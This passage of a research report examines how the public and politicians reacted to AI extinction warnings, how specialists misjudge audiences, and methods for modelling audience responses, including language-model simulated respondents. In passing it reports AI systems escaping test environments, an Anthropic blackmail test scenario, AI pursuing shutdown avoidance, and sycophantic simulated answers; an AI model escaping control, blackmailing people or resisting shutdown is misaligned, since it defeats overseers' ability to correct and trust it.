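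The plaintiffs don't dispute the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. They object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. But the July letter had already described the intense competitive pressure on companies not to slow down alone.

The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, but Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem in his essay and asked the government to permit such talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had replied that the companies needn't wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work. Amodei correctly identified the legal risk six days before the suit, although he gave no probability that anyone would sue.

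The digital rights campaigner Evan Greer took a similar position to the plaintiffs. In a statement quoted by Truthout, she said that nobody should trust AI companies to regulate themselves, but that people should believe them about the danger and demand strict laws. So even if a forecaster expects people to distrust the companies, that distrust may not make them less afraid of AI, and may make them more afraid.

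### Crying wolf

In 2023, after the first surge of attention, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, wrote that the warnings might have succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the public would meanwhile see many benefits, some ordinary harms and no catastrophe. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 might look silly, just when the real danger was approaching and the field needed support again.

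The author also expected pushback from AI researchers, because most of them probably didn't see the danger as serious and imminent. Politicians who had spoken up might be embarrassed. Researchers who studied AI's present harms were likely to look as if they had been right all along, so the author advised the field not to antagonize them.

A commenter replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. The author agreed that this was plausible or even likely. Another commenter expected the opposite, because useful and apparently harmless products would make the public less willing to believe in the danger.

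So far, the commenter who expected concern to last has been closer to the truth. AI systems escaped from test environments in 2026, and the extinction warning reached far more people than it had in 2023. Some AI researchers pushed back, as the author predicted, but Lambert believes a substantial group of employees at the leading laboratories hold views like Coxon's. The loudest opposition came from politicians. The author's main scenario can't be judged until 2028, and it applied only if dangerous AI was still far off.

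People who warn about AI are already being accused of crying wolf, before any of the deadlines in their predictions has passed. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said "we've all seen this movie before" and described a familiar pattern of people announcing that everyone will be dead in ten years. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, Trump said that the people worried about AI had made the same kind of prediction about climate change, and that it "never worked out for them". Climate change is real, but the comparison can still be politically effective. AI researchers can lose credibility over predictions that other people made, or that nobody made in quite that form.

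Johnson's version also left out the probabilities. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. If the true figure is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that humanity will still be here in 2036, and Johnson will seem to have been right.

Ten uneventful years would be only weak evidence against Hubinger. Suppose a listener can't decide between one expert who puts the risk at 10 percent and another who puts it at 0.1 percent, and gives each a 50 percent chance of being right. If nothing happens, the chance that she should give the more worried expert is

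0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 0.47

If the harm doesn't occur, confidence in the more worried expert should fall only from 50 to 47 percent. If that expert had said the harm was 70 percent likely, confidence should fall to 23 percent. The public will probably lose more confidence than this, especially if people remember the warning and forget the number. A warning may also look mistaken because it led to better safeguards that prevented the harm.

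### How much of this could anyone have foreseen?

Trump's opposition was the easiest to predict. He had announced a $500 billion AI infrastructure project days into his second term, and in August 2026 he had called people who opposed data centres "backwards and poor". He had also spent years calling climate change a hoax. In early September, a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance that he would reject any prominent call to slow AI down at 90 percent.

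It was nearly as predictable that people would ask about Coxon's backers and the companies' motives, because the scholarship and the grants were on the public record and the heads of AI companies had been warning about their own products since 2023. A lawsuit of some kind was a reasonable guess once rival companies began discussing a joint slowdown, but it would have been much harder to guess that the plaintiffs would be subscribers who thought AI might kill them.

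Criticism from a United Nations scientific panel on AI was less obvious. Gulf News' *Panel warns apocalyptic AI rhetoric obscures real but uncertain technology risks* reports that three members spoke about such rhetoric at an event during the General Assembly. One was Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in calmer debate. She said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, doesn't work for such a company and had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but he said that if one side shouts, someone else can shout just as loudly.

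Even the foreseeable responses may not count as backlash as this report defines it, because nobody has shown that they left the cause worse off than silence would have. Trump, for example, had opposed AI regulation before Coxon became publicly known.

### Has fear of backlash done more harm than backlash?

In fact-checking, the fear that corrections would backfire was probably a harmful mistake, though nobody has counted how many falsehoods went uncorrected because of it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues write that people often cite the backfire effect as a reason not to correct misinformation, and they advise communicators to stop using it as a reason.

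Nyhan gives an example from American health policy in which the harm is easier to see. After a false rumour about "death panels", legislators dropped a plan to pay for voluntary talks between doctors and elderly patients about end-of-life care. Officials later withdrew a similar regulation for fear of more controversy, and it did not take effect until 2015, so patients went without the benefit for several years. The fear may have been justified at the time, since the rumour had already defeated the plan once.

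It is harder to tell whether AI researchers have made the same mistake. Coxon wrote that senior people expressed their fears privately, and several spoke publicly only after he did. If they kept quiet because they expected ridicule or dismissal, what happened in September suggests they overestimated the danger to themselves. But they may have had other reasons, such as loyalty or confidentiality agreements, and speaking was safer once colleagues were doing it too. Nobody has published a survey of why they waited.

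### Speaking plainly or holding back

The experiments on readers give little support to the idea that a blunt claim makes people believe the opposite, which is a reason to speak plainly. Some advocates add that many people already worry about AI without realizing how many others do, and that open discussion would help them find out. Restraint also has a drawback if the danger is close, because politicians can't respond to fears that experts share only with each other.

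People who favour restraint worry mostly about what happens later. Lambert fears that supporters of rapid development will dismiss every safety concern as "doomer" delusion, including serious risks short of extinction, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. Bengio wants experts to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. The 2023 note recommended telling the public that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. Nyhan's research also suggests not linking a factual claim to one political party. That was difficult in Coxon's case, because a senator and a governor from the same side of American politics quoted him within a day.

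Much of this disagreement is about certainty and tone, so a researcher can often follow both kinds of advice. If she believes there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years, she can say so without softening it, and add that she therefore expects no catastrophe in that time. Nobody has tested whether adding this would weaken the warning, but in the British study of health news described earlier, caveats in press releases did not seem to deter journalists.

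## Why do specialists misjudge audiences, and what models them better?

A researcher who has worked on a subject for years can't easily read her own summary as a stranger would. Psychologists have identified several errors that could mislead her, although their studies used students and everyday material, not AI risk.

### The curse of knowledge

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to recognize about half the songs, but listeners recognized only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads, while the listeners had only the taps to go on.

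People who know something find it hard to predict the judgments of people who don't, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Newton never published her famous experiment on this effect outside her dissertation.

Vocabulary causes the same problem in AI risk. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The concept is basic to the field, but only 21 percent of AI experts in one survey had heard of it. Missing context can matter as much as missing vocabulary. Anthropic's researchers knew how artificial the blackmail scenario behind their 96 percent figure was, but people who read only the headline did not.

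### Overestimating how well others understand

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested whether speakers can tell when they have been clear. In each of 40 pairs, one person read ambiguous sentences aloud, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun," and tried to convey one of two meanings. The listener then chose between the meanings. The researchers told speakers in advance that the sentences were ambiguous.

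Listeners misunderstood 39 percent of the sentences. In 46 percent of those cases, the speaker thought the listener had understood. The opposite mistake was rarer: when listeners did understand, speakers thought they had failed only 12 percent of the time. Together these figures imply that speakers expected listeners to understand about 72 percent of the sentences, compared with the 61 percent they actually understood. (The university's news article, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, has the 46 percent the wrong way round, as the share of apparent successes that were really failures. That doesn't fit its other figures.)

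The researchers also played recordings to people who knew what each speaker meant but had not spoken the sentences themselves. These people had the same knowledge as the speakers but did not systematically overestimate how well listeners understood, so the curse of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Keysar suggested that the effort of speaking makes people believe they control the result.

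A colleague who knows the research but did not write the summary may therefore judge its clarity better than the writer. She will still miss some problems because she shares the writer's vocabulary. Knowing the readers personally doesn't help the writer, since people overestimate their clarity more with friends than with strangers.

Readers also overestimate how much they understand. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's meaning more in Spanish than in a Chinese dialect, because the similarity of Spanish to Italian made them more confident. Ordinary words with technical meanings, such as "alignment" or "agent", could have the same effect on newspaper readers, though nobody seems to have tested this. If they do, asking readers what a summary means would reveal more than asking them whether it is clear.

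### The false consensus effect

People also tend to assume that others would react as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62 percent of other students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33 percent.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes later pointed out that such estimates can be reasonable. Suppose a student has no idea what share of people would agree and considers every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Her own decision is then the only evidence she has. By Bayes' rule, she should estimate

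(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) ≈ 67 percent

if she agreed, and 33 percent if she refused. The students' estimates were very close to these.

People make a mistake when they have better evidence of how others will react and still rely on their own reaction. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that people kept doing this even after learning about the bias and seeing how others had answered.

An AI risk researcher has better evidence, including polls, and knows that her career makes her unusual. Trippenbach and colleagues expect readers in their own field, AI safety, to find their conclusion counterintuitive, because warnings of mortal danger moved those readers to act.

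### What AI researchers worry about

Specialists can also wrongly assume that the public differs from them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) expected AI researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of those contacted. They compared the answers with a 2023 survey of the British public.

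| Question | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI can't have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |
| Three most common concerns | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime | The same three |
| Fourth most common concern | Less social interaction | Worse customer service |

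The prediction was right about benefits and mostly wrong about risks. A researcher who relied on it might spend her introduction persuading readers to worry about disinformation when they already do. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from many countries, but those in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

The survey also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent of the 3,718 people who answered gave a response that the team classified as existential risk, while 5.4 percent were most worried about the public misunderstanding AI.

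In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam explains how she and the team sorted the answers by hand, and writes that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story". Another 4.0 percent named alignment and control. Adding the categories for advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment would bring the total to at most 12 percent, because one answer could count in several categories.

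A different question gives a very different impression. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a survey in which AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Half said 5 percent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a "doomer" perspective.

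Both results can be true. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But each question suited the people who asked it. AI Impacts studies existential risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI safety research for putting speculative dangers ahead of immediate ones. Journalists could reach opposite conclusions about whether AI researchers fear extinction, depending on which survey they cite.

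The answers are also old. The team collected them in June and July 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (Tech Brew, 2025), and two years before AI systems escaped from test environments. The team also didn't ask researchers to guess what the public thinks, so the survey doesn't measure how well they would have done.

### Ways to model an audience

An audience model is any explicit account of how a group will respond to something. The table compares the main kinds.

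| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Match with real reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey, sometimes with segmentation | Answers from a large sample | Opinions, and groups of people with similar ones | Good for opinions, poor for actions |
| Focus group | Discussion among about ten people | Reasons, misunderstandings and useful wording | Good for finding problems, poor for ranking messages |
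| Ratings of persuasiveness | People's judgments of several drafts | A ranking of the drafts | Little better than guessing |
| Randomized pretest | Drafts shown to random groups | The effect of each draft on opinion | The best available for comparing drafts |
| Simulated respondents | A draft and descriptions of imaginary people | A predicted effect | Often the right direction, but too large |
| Prediction market | A precise question and traders' bets | A probability | Apparently untested for research publicity |

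### Surveys, segments and focus groups

Surveys are a good guide to what people will say they think, but not to what they will do. Trippenbach and colleagues note that in various polls about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even after the 2023 pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Someone who had seen only the polls would probably have expected the extinction warnings to prompt more searches.

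Averages can also hide large differences between people, so some researchers divide the public into segments. The Seismic Foundation, where two of the authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Participants answered 15 questions by placing themselves on a scale between two opposing statements.

The analysts first combined questions that people tended to answer in similar ways, using a method called principal component analysis. Three of the resulting scales accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the answers. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a blend of overlapping bell-shaped clusters and calculates each person's probability of belonging to each one. Extra clusters nearly always improve the fit, so the analysts chose the number that minimized

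BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of people and L the likelihood of the data under the model. With 10,000 people, an extra parameter is worthwhile only if it raises ln(L) by more than about 4.6. This procedure gave 20 segments. The foundation picked out five whose members were more concerned about AI, or felt their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more likely to take civic action.

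The method will divide opinions into clusters even if they vary smoothly, so finding 20 segments doesn't prove that there are 20 kinds of people. The segments also depend on what people said about themselves. To test whether a supposedly receptive segment really is, researchers would need to show the same message to people inside and outside it, with a control group for each.

Segments are still a useful check on false consensus. O'Donovan and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which 41 percent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public. A scientist with this view who writes for people like herself is therefore writing for about a fifth of the public.

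Focus groups are too small to measure opinion, but they are good at revealing misunderstandings. If 20 percent of readers would misread a sentence, the chance that a group of ten includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

The moderator still has to ask what people think the sentence means, because readers who misunderstand it are unlikely to say so unprompted. Focus groups can also show what people already know. Participants in Seismic's groups repeatedly brought up two teenagers whose deaths had been linked to chatbots, while most participants in Engagious's groups had never heard of the attack on Hugging Face.

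### Asking people which message is persuasive

Many organizations show people several drafts and ask which is most convincing. The evidence for this method seems good. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people thought a message was and their attitudes.

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined whether the higher-rated of two drafts also works better, which is what message designers need to know. Across 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated one worked better in only 58 percent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. The average correlation between the messages' ratings and their actual effects was about zero.

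Both results can be correct, because the 0.41 comes from comparing people and O'Keefe's figures come from comparing messages. In this invented example, three people see draft A and three others see draft B. Each person rates the draft's persuasiveness and then their own support for AI regulation, both out of ten.

| Draft | Ratings of persuasiveness | Support afterwards | Average rating | Average support |
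|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 6, 3 | 8, 5, 2 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 8, 5, 2 | 9, 6, 3 | 5 | 6 |

Ratings and support have a correlation of 0.92 across the six people. But draft A has the higher rating and draft B produces more support, so anyone choosing by rating would pick the wrong draft.

People who already favour regulation will tend to rate any argument for it as persuasive and to support regulation afterwards, even if the argument had no effect on them. Their ratings could easily depend more on their existing views than on the drafts.

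Other researchers have defended the method against O'Keefe's criticism. As with the practitioners' predictions, the messages may have differed too little for anyone to rank them. Errors in measuring the actual effects would also make the ratings look worse than they are.

Even so, O'Keefe's results weaken the finding described earlier that messages about jobs ranked first and those about existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages were most compelling, and the answers may not match what would change minds or lead people to act.

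### Randomized pretests

In a pretest, an organization tries a message on a sample of its audience before releasing it. If the organization randomly assigns people to different drafts and then measures everyone's opinion, it doesn't need anyone to judge what is persuasive.

Opinions are easier to measure than behaviour, and they seem to be an adequate substitute for choosing between messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* reviewed 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of different kinds of messages was very similar whether it was measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. So if one draft changes more minds than another in a pretest, it will probably also lead more people to act, although the review doesn't show how many.

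The main cost is the number of participants. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers and δ is the true difference between groups. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised one rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation were 1 point, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect that effect. But two drafts of the same warning might differ by only a quarter as much, and detecting that would take about 3,300 people per draft.

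An organization choosing between two drafts doesn't need that much certainty, because it has to publish one of them anyway. If 500 people rate each draft and the true difference is 0.07 points, the better draft would get the higher average about 87 percent of the time. The earlier figures suggest an experienced practitioner would choose correctly roughly 53 percent of the time, although that was for different messages.

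### Simulated respondents

Language models can take the place of participants, which makes a test much cheaper. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, 2024). They gave GPT-4 the materials from each experiment and asked it to answer as various imaginary people would. They then compared the simulated answers between groups, as they would with real answers.

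GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones, at least as high as human forecasters' predictions did. If effects follow a bell curve, predictions this accurate would identify the larger of two effects about 82 percent of the time. GPT-4 could have memorized some of the results, but the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when the model's training data ended.

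The peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature in July 2026, with a slightly different set of effects. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports that GPT-4 usually got the direction right but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects. GPT-4 was much less accurate on a second collection of 15 very large studies.

Large studies of this kind typically compare many ways of changing the same outcome, which is closer to choosing between drafts. A forecaster could do well across 70 unrelated experiments just by knowing that some subjects are easier to influence than others, and still be unable to rank two messages about AI. The 82 percent figure is therefore probably too optimistic for ranking such messages.

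More recent tests have found the same strengths and weaknesses. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) simulated an experiment in which people read news-style passages about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. Given only demographic descriptions of the people, the model Qwen reproduced the pattern of effects well, with a correlation of 0.85, but exaggerated their size. The passages changed real people's opinions on the relevant topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, and simulated opinions by 0.64. Richer descriptions reduced the simulated change to between 0.39 and 0.48. Another model, Gemma, also exaggerated the effects, but less.

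Forecasters can't correct simulated effects by halving them all, because the amount of exaggeration depends on the model and the method. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects and which people they were strongest for varied between models. This variation is a serious problem for predicting a backlash in one particular group.

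A simulation can also look convincing without being accurate. Researchers often check simulated answers by comparing their averages and spread with those in real surveys. According to *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), this comparison shows little about whether a simulation can predict a message's effects. Across countries, the correlation between how realistic the answers were and how accurate the predicted effects were was close to zero, and choosing prompts that made the answers more realistic sometimes made the predictions less accurate. For example, a simulation could match a poll in which 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast and still be badly wrong about how many would change their minds after reading a paper.

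The same problem affects attempts to improve the models through training. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. In studies the models had not seen, the best model's predictions were 36 percent closer to the distribution of real answers. But a model can match that distribution more closely without getting better at predicting the difference between two groups.

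Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* (2025) reports that simulated answers are also often biased, sycophantic or less varied than real ones, and that the models don't generalize well to new settings. Sycophancy might explain some of the exaggerated effects, if simulated readers agree too easily with whatever they read. Lack of variety could hide a small angry minority that a forecaster of backlash may need to find.

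Predicting individuals is harder still. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", simulations of particular people, don't yet replicate those people's views. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a study in which 1,511 Serbian adults said whether they would like, dislike, comment on, share or ignore 56 invented social media posts. The researchers then asked 27 language models to predict the answers.

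The models were right 70.7 percent of the time on average, but always predicting the most common response would have been right about 79.3 percent of the time. In a second test, which included only likes and dislikes, the best models were right about 65.5 percent of the time when both responses counted equally, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving the models much more information about each person hardly helped.

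Simulations are probably most useful for narrowing down a long list of drafts before testing a few on real people. They can also make those tests slightly more precise. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated samples unreliable as a replacement for people and study ways to combine the two. The simplest method is

estimate = average prediction for a large sample + average (real answer − prediction) for the people surveyed

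Suppose a model predicts that readers of a draft will rate their concern about AI at 70 out of 100 on average. If a random sample of 300 real readers gives ratings that average 12 points lower than the model predicted for them, subtracting 12 from 70 gives an estimate of 58. This corrects for the model's general tendency to exaggerate, because the 12-point gap measures that tendency.

The gain depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If its predictions correlate at 0.3 with people's real answers, the method can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most 9 percent, which is equivalent to recruiting about 10 percent more people.

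### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people bet on whether something will happen. A contract might pay $1 if at least one national newspaper covers a paper within 30 days. A price of 20 cents implies a roughly 20 percent chance of coverage. Traders can use anything they know, including which reporters are interested and what else is likely to be in the news that week.

Markets have done fairly well at predicting some scientific results. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on markets in which researchers bet on whether 41 psychology findings would replicate. The markets correctly predicted 71 percent of the outcomes. No one seems to have run a similar test on press coverage of research.

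Few people would bet on an obscure paper in such a market unless someone paid them to take part, and a trader could make money by betting on coverage and then emailing a reporter. The market would also have to describe the paper before its release, so a public market could draw attention to a result the researchers were considering keeping quiet.

A market can't easily show whether publishing is a good idea either. An organization could open one market on coverage if it publishes in March and another on coverage if it publishes in June, and refund the bets for the month it doesn't choose. But traders might expect it to choose March only if AI is already in the news. The March price would then be higher even if the choice of month had no effect on coverage.

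### Why these methods miss so much

Apart from prediction markets, all these methods measure how people respond once a message is in front of them. A survey company pays participants to read the whole text, and a researcher puts it directly into a language model's prompt. Outside a study, most people never see a given message, and many of those who do scroll past it. As a rough approximation,

change in average opinion = share of people who read the message × average effect on those readers

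If a careful explanation raises its readers' concern by 4 points but reaches 1 percent of the public, average concern rises by 0.04 points. A cruder version that raises its readers' concern by 1 point but reaches 10 percent of the public raises the average by 0.1 points. The careful explanation would still do better in a pretest, because everyone in a pretest has to read the message.

The people who choose to read something may also respond differently from those a researcher pays to read it. In experiments for their 2013 book on American political television, *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?*, Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson let some participants switch to entertainment programmes. Partisan news had less effect overall when people could avoid it. Similarly, the people most open to persuasion about AI risk could be the least likely to read about it.

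Rival messages are easier to include in a test, because researchers can show half the participants a critic's reply. But the researchers have to guess which reply will matter. In August 2026, someone testing a warning about extinction could reasonably have included an accusation of hype, but probably not a president calling the danger a hoax after the heads of rival laboratories had agreed to slow down.

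Sudden events are the hardest to test for. A good pretest of Jacob Coxon's thread might have estimated quite accurately how it would affect a typical reader, but it could not have shown that Evan Hubinger would publicly agree with him, or how many people would see the thread. A language model trained before July 2026 would have had no information about the attack on Hugging Face unless the prompt described it.

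Researchers can avoid forced exposure by randomizing publication, as King, Schneer and White did with news stories that readers were free to ignore. An organization with only one paper to release can't do this.

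## What training or experience would make predictions reliable?

Communicating well and predicting reactions are different skills. A scientist who gives lively talks may have no idea which newspapers will report them. Most training for scientists teaches only communication, and the evidence that it works is weak.

### A semester of practice

Trainers usually judge a communication course by asking the students what they thought of it. For *Assessment by Audiences Shows Little Effect of Science Communication Training*, Rubega, Burgio and colleagues (2020) had audiences assess the scientists they trained. Between 2016 and 2018 they taught a 15-week course to 29 young scientists at the University of Connecticut, nearly all of them graduate students. The first four weeks covered theory and the other eleven were practice. Journalism students interviewed each scientist twice on camera and wrote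 a news story from each interview, and the class then worked out what the reporter hadn't understood.

The researchers paired each trainee with a graduate student who did not take the course but had the same gender, first language and, where possible, field. At the start and end of the semester, everyone recorded a video of up to three minutes explaining how the scientific process works. Each semester, between 400 and 700 undergraduates rated the videos for clarity, engagement and credibility on a seven-point scale. Each undergraduate watched only one video, so nobody could compare a speaker's two attempts.

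Trainees' scores rose by about a fifth to a quarter of a point. The untrained students' scores rose almost as much, so the course added less than a fifth of a point, too little to distinguish from zero. Rubega, Capers and Wyss wrote in The Conversation that the trainees had praised the course.

The trainees also thought more highly of their skills than the audience did. The table compares the median ratings after the course.

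| Quality | Trainees' rating of themselves | Audience's rating of trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.60 | 4.76 |
| Engagement | 5.37 | 3.40 |
| Credibility | 5.95 | 4.30 |

The trainees were rating their general abilities and not one particular video, so these self-ratings aren't quite forecasts of a reaction. But they suggest that the trainees had not learned to see themselves as an audience does, even after a semester of watching reporters misunderstand them. Nobody asked the trainees to rate themselves before the course, so the gap may have been even larger then.

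Audience members disagreed widely about the speakers, even those with the highest and lowest scores. A researcher who tries out a talk on one friend therefore learns little about how an audience will react.

The experiment has weaknesses. The trainees had chosen to take the course, and a study of 29 pairs could miss a modest benefit. Everyone also had to speak on the same topic, so trainees could not gain by choosing a more interesting one.

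### What the trainees did differently

Capers, Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues (2022) studied the same videos again in *What Did They Learn?* to see whether the trainees' behaviour had changed. The trainees used jargon an average of 3.3 times per talk, down from 4.7 before the course, while the untrained students' use barely changed. But the trainees also used more uncommon words that weren't jargon, so their overall score for difficult vocabulary hardly changed.

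Most of the trainees' other habits stayed the same. By one count, the number who used at least one story, metaphor or analogy rose from 17 to 22, which could easily be chance. Their sentences were no simpler, and they smiled and paused about as often as before. Yet audiences gave higher ratings to speakers who smiled and varied their tone, and lower ratings to those who often paused. Contrary to standard advice, viewers found the subject less relevant to their own interests when a talk's wording was easier.

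The trainees had known for 15 weeks that they would have to answer the same question again, but most apparently hadn't prepared. Capers and colleagues suspect the trainees confused understanding a technique with being able to use it.

A newer course had more encouraging results. *How to talk about science in ways that are comprehensible and interesting?* (Fick, Hendriks and Thies, 2025) evaluated one day of training for 44 master's students in Germany. Before and after the training, students had two minutes to describe their own project, usually a bachelor's thesis, to an imaginary acquaintance without a degree. Afterward, more of them used vivid examples and explained why the subject mattered to the listener. Their average score on a knowledge test rose from 18 to 57 percent.

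But their jargon did not fall significantly, and their average sentence grew from 19 words to 21. The German course therefore failed to change the one thing that the Connecticut course had changed, though it did change roughly what the Connecticut course had not. It is only a possible counterexample, because it had no control group and no audience rated the talks. The students had also spent the day working on the same thesis, which might have improved the second talk even without the teaching. But Fick and colleagues cite two other courses after which outside reviewers gave trainees higher ratings, so the Connecticut result may not hold everywhere.

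Neither course tested whether students had become better at predicting an audience's reaction.

### When experience teaches

Experience could still teach people to predict reactions even if courses don't. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers that this kind of expertise develops only under specific conditions. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about experts, agreed on two of these conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and people need long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback to learn those cues.

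An experienced nurse can sense that a baby is becoming seriously ill because the illness has reliable signs and the nurse has had the chance to learn them. Stock pickers can't learn to predict prices this way, because any reliable public cue would already have changed the price.

People can't tell from their own confidence whether they have met these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about later candidates.

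The four outcomes that people most often want to predict meet the conditions to very different degrees.

| Outcome | Are there reliable cues? | Is feedback prompt and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Some, mainly the past reach of the account, but chance matters a great deal | Yes, within days |
| Accuracy of coverage | Probably, because news stories tend to exaggerate when the press release does | Yes, if someone compares the stories with the paper |
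| Persuasive effect | Few that hold from one campaign to the next | Almost none without an experiment |
| Backlash | Some for known opponents, few for slower effects | Slow, and nobody sees what silence would have brought |

Real expertise seems most likely in predicting how accurately reporters will describe a study. A university press officer may handle dozens of releases a year and can read the resulting stories within days. If she warns that reporters will change "in a simulation" to "in real life", a researcher has good reason to listen, although nobody seems to have tested how well press officers make such predictions.

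Kahneman and Klein also thought that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud. So even though political practitioners have a poor record at predicting what will persuade people, that is no reason to ignore what they say about reporters.

Feedback can also be misleading when a prediction affects the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Similarly, if a press officer telephones six reporters about the papers she expects to do well and announces the others in a mass email, her predictions will come true partly because she acted on them.

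### Can people learn to forecast?

The best evidence that people can learn to predict reliably comes from forecasts of world politics, not of media reactions. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament among five university teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran during the tournament. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events over two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

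The project randomly assigned some volunteers to about 45 minutes of training, which taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. It also assigned some to work alone and others to teams that shared information online. The table gives average Brier scores in the first year on Brier's original scale, where answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

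| Forecasters | First week of a question | Last week of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| In teams, trained | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Over four years, training improved Brier scores by 6 to 12 percent. In the final year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used. Comparing an event with similar past events was associated with better accuracy, but using the principles from a module on political science was not.

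The evidence on practice is mixed. Forecasters who revised their forecast on a question more often were more accurate, but forecasters who had taken part in an earlier year did not do significantly better than newcomers. Years of experience may therefore be a poor measure of a forecaster's skill.

Some people consistently forecast well. The project put the top 2 percent of its first-year forecasters into elite teams, and the next year they beat every other group by a wide margin. If they had just been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average. Working together probably helped them too. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, also found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time.

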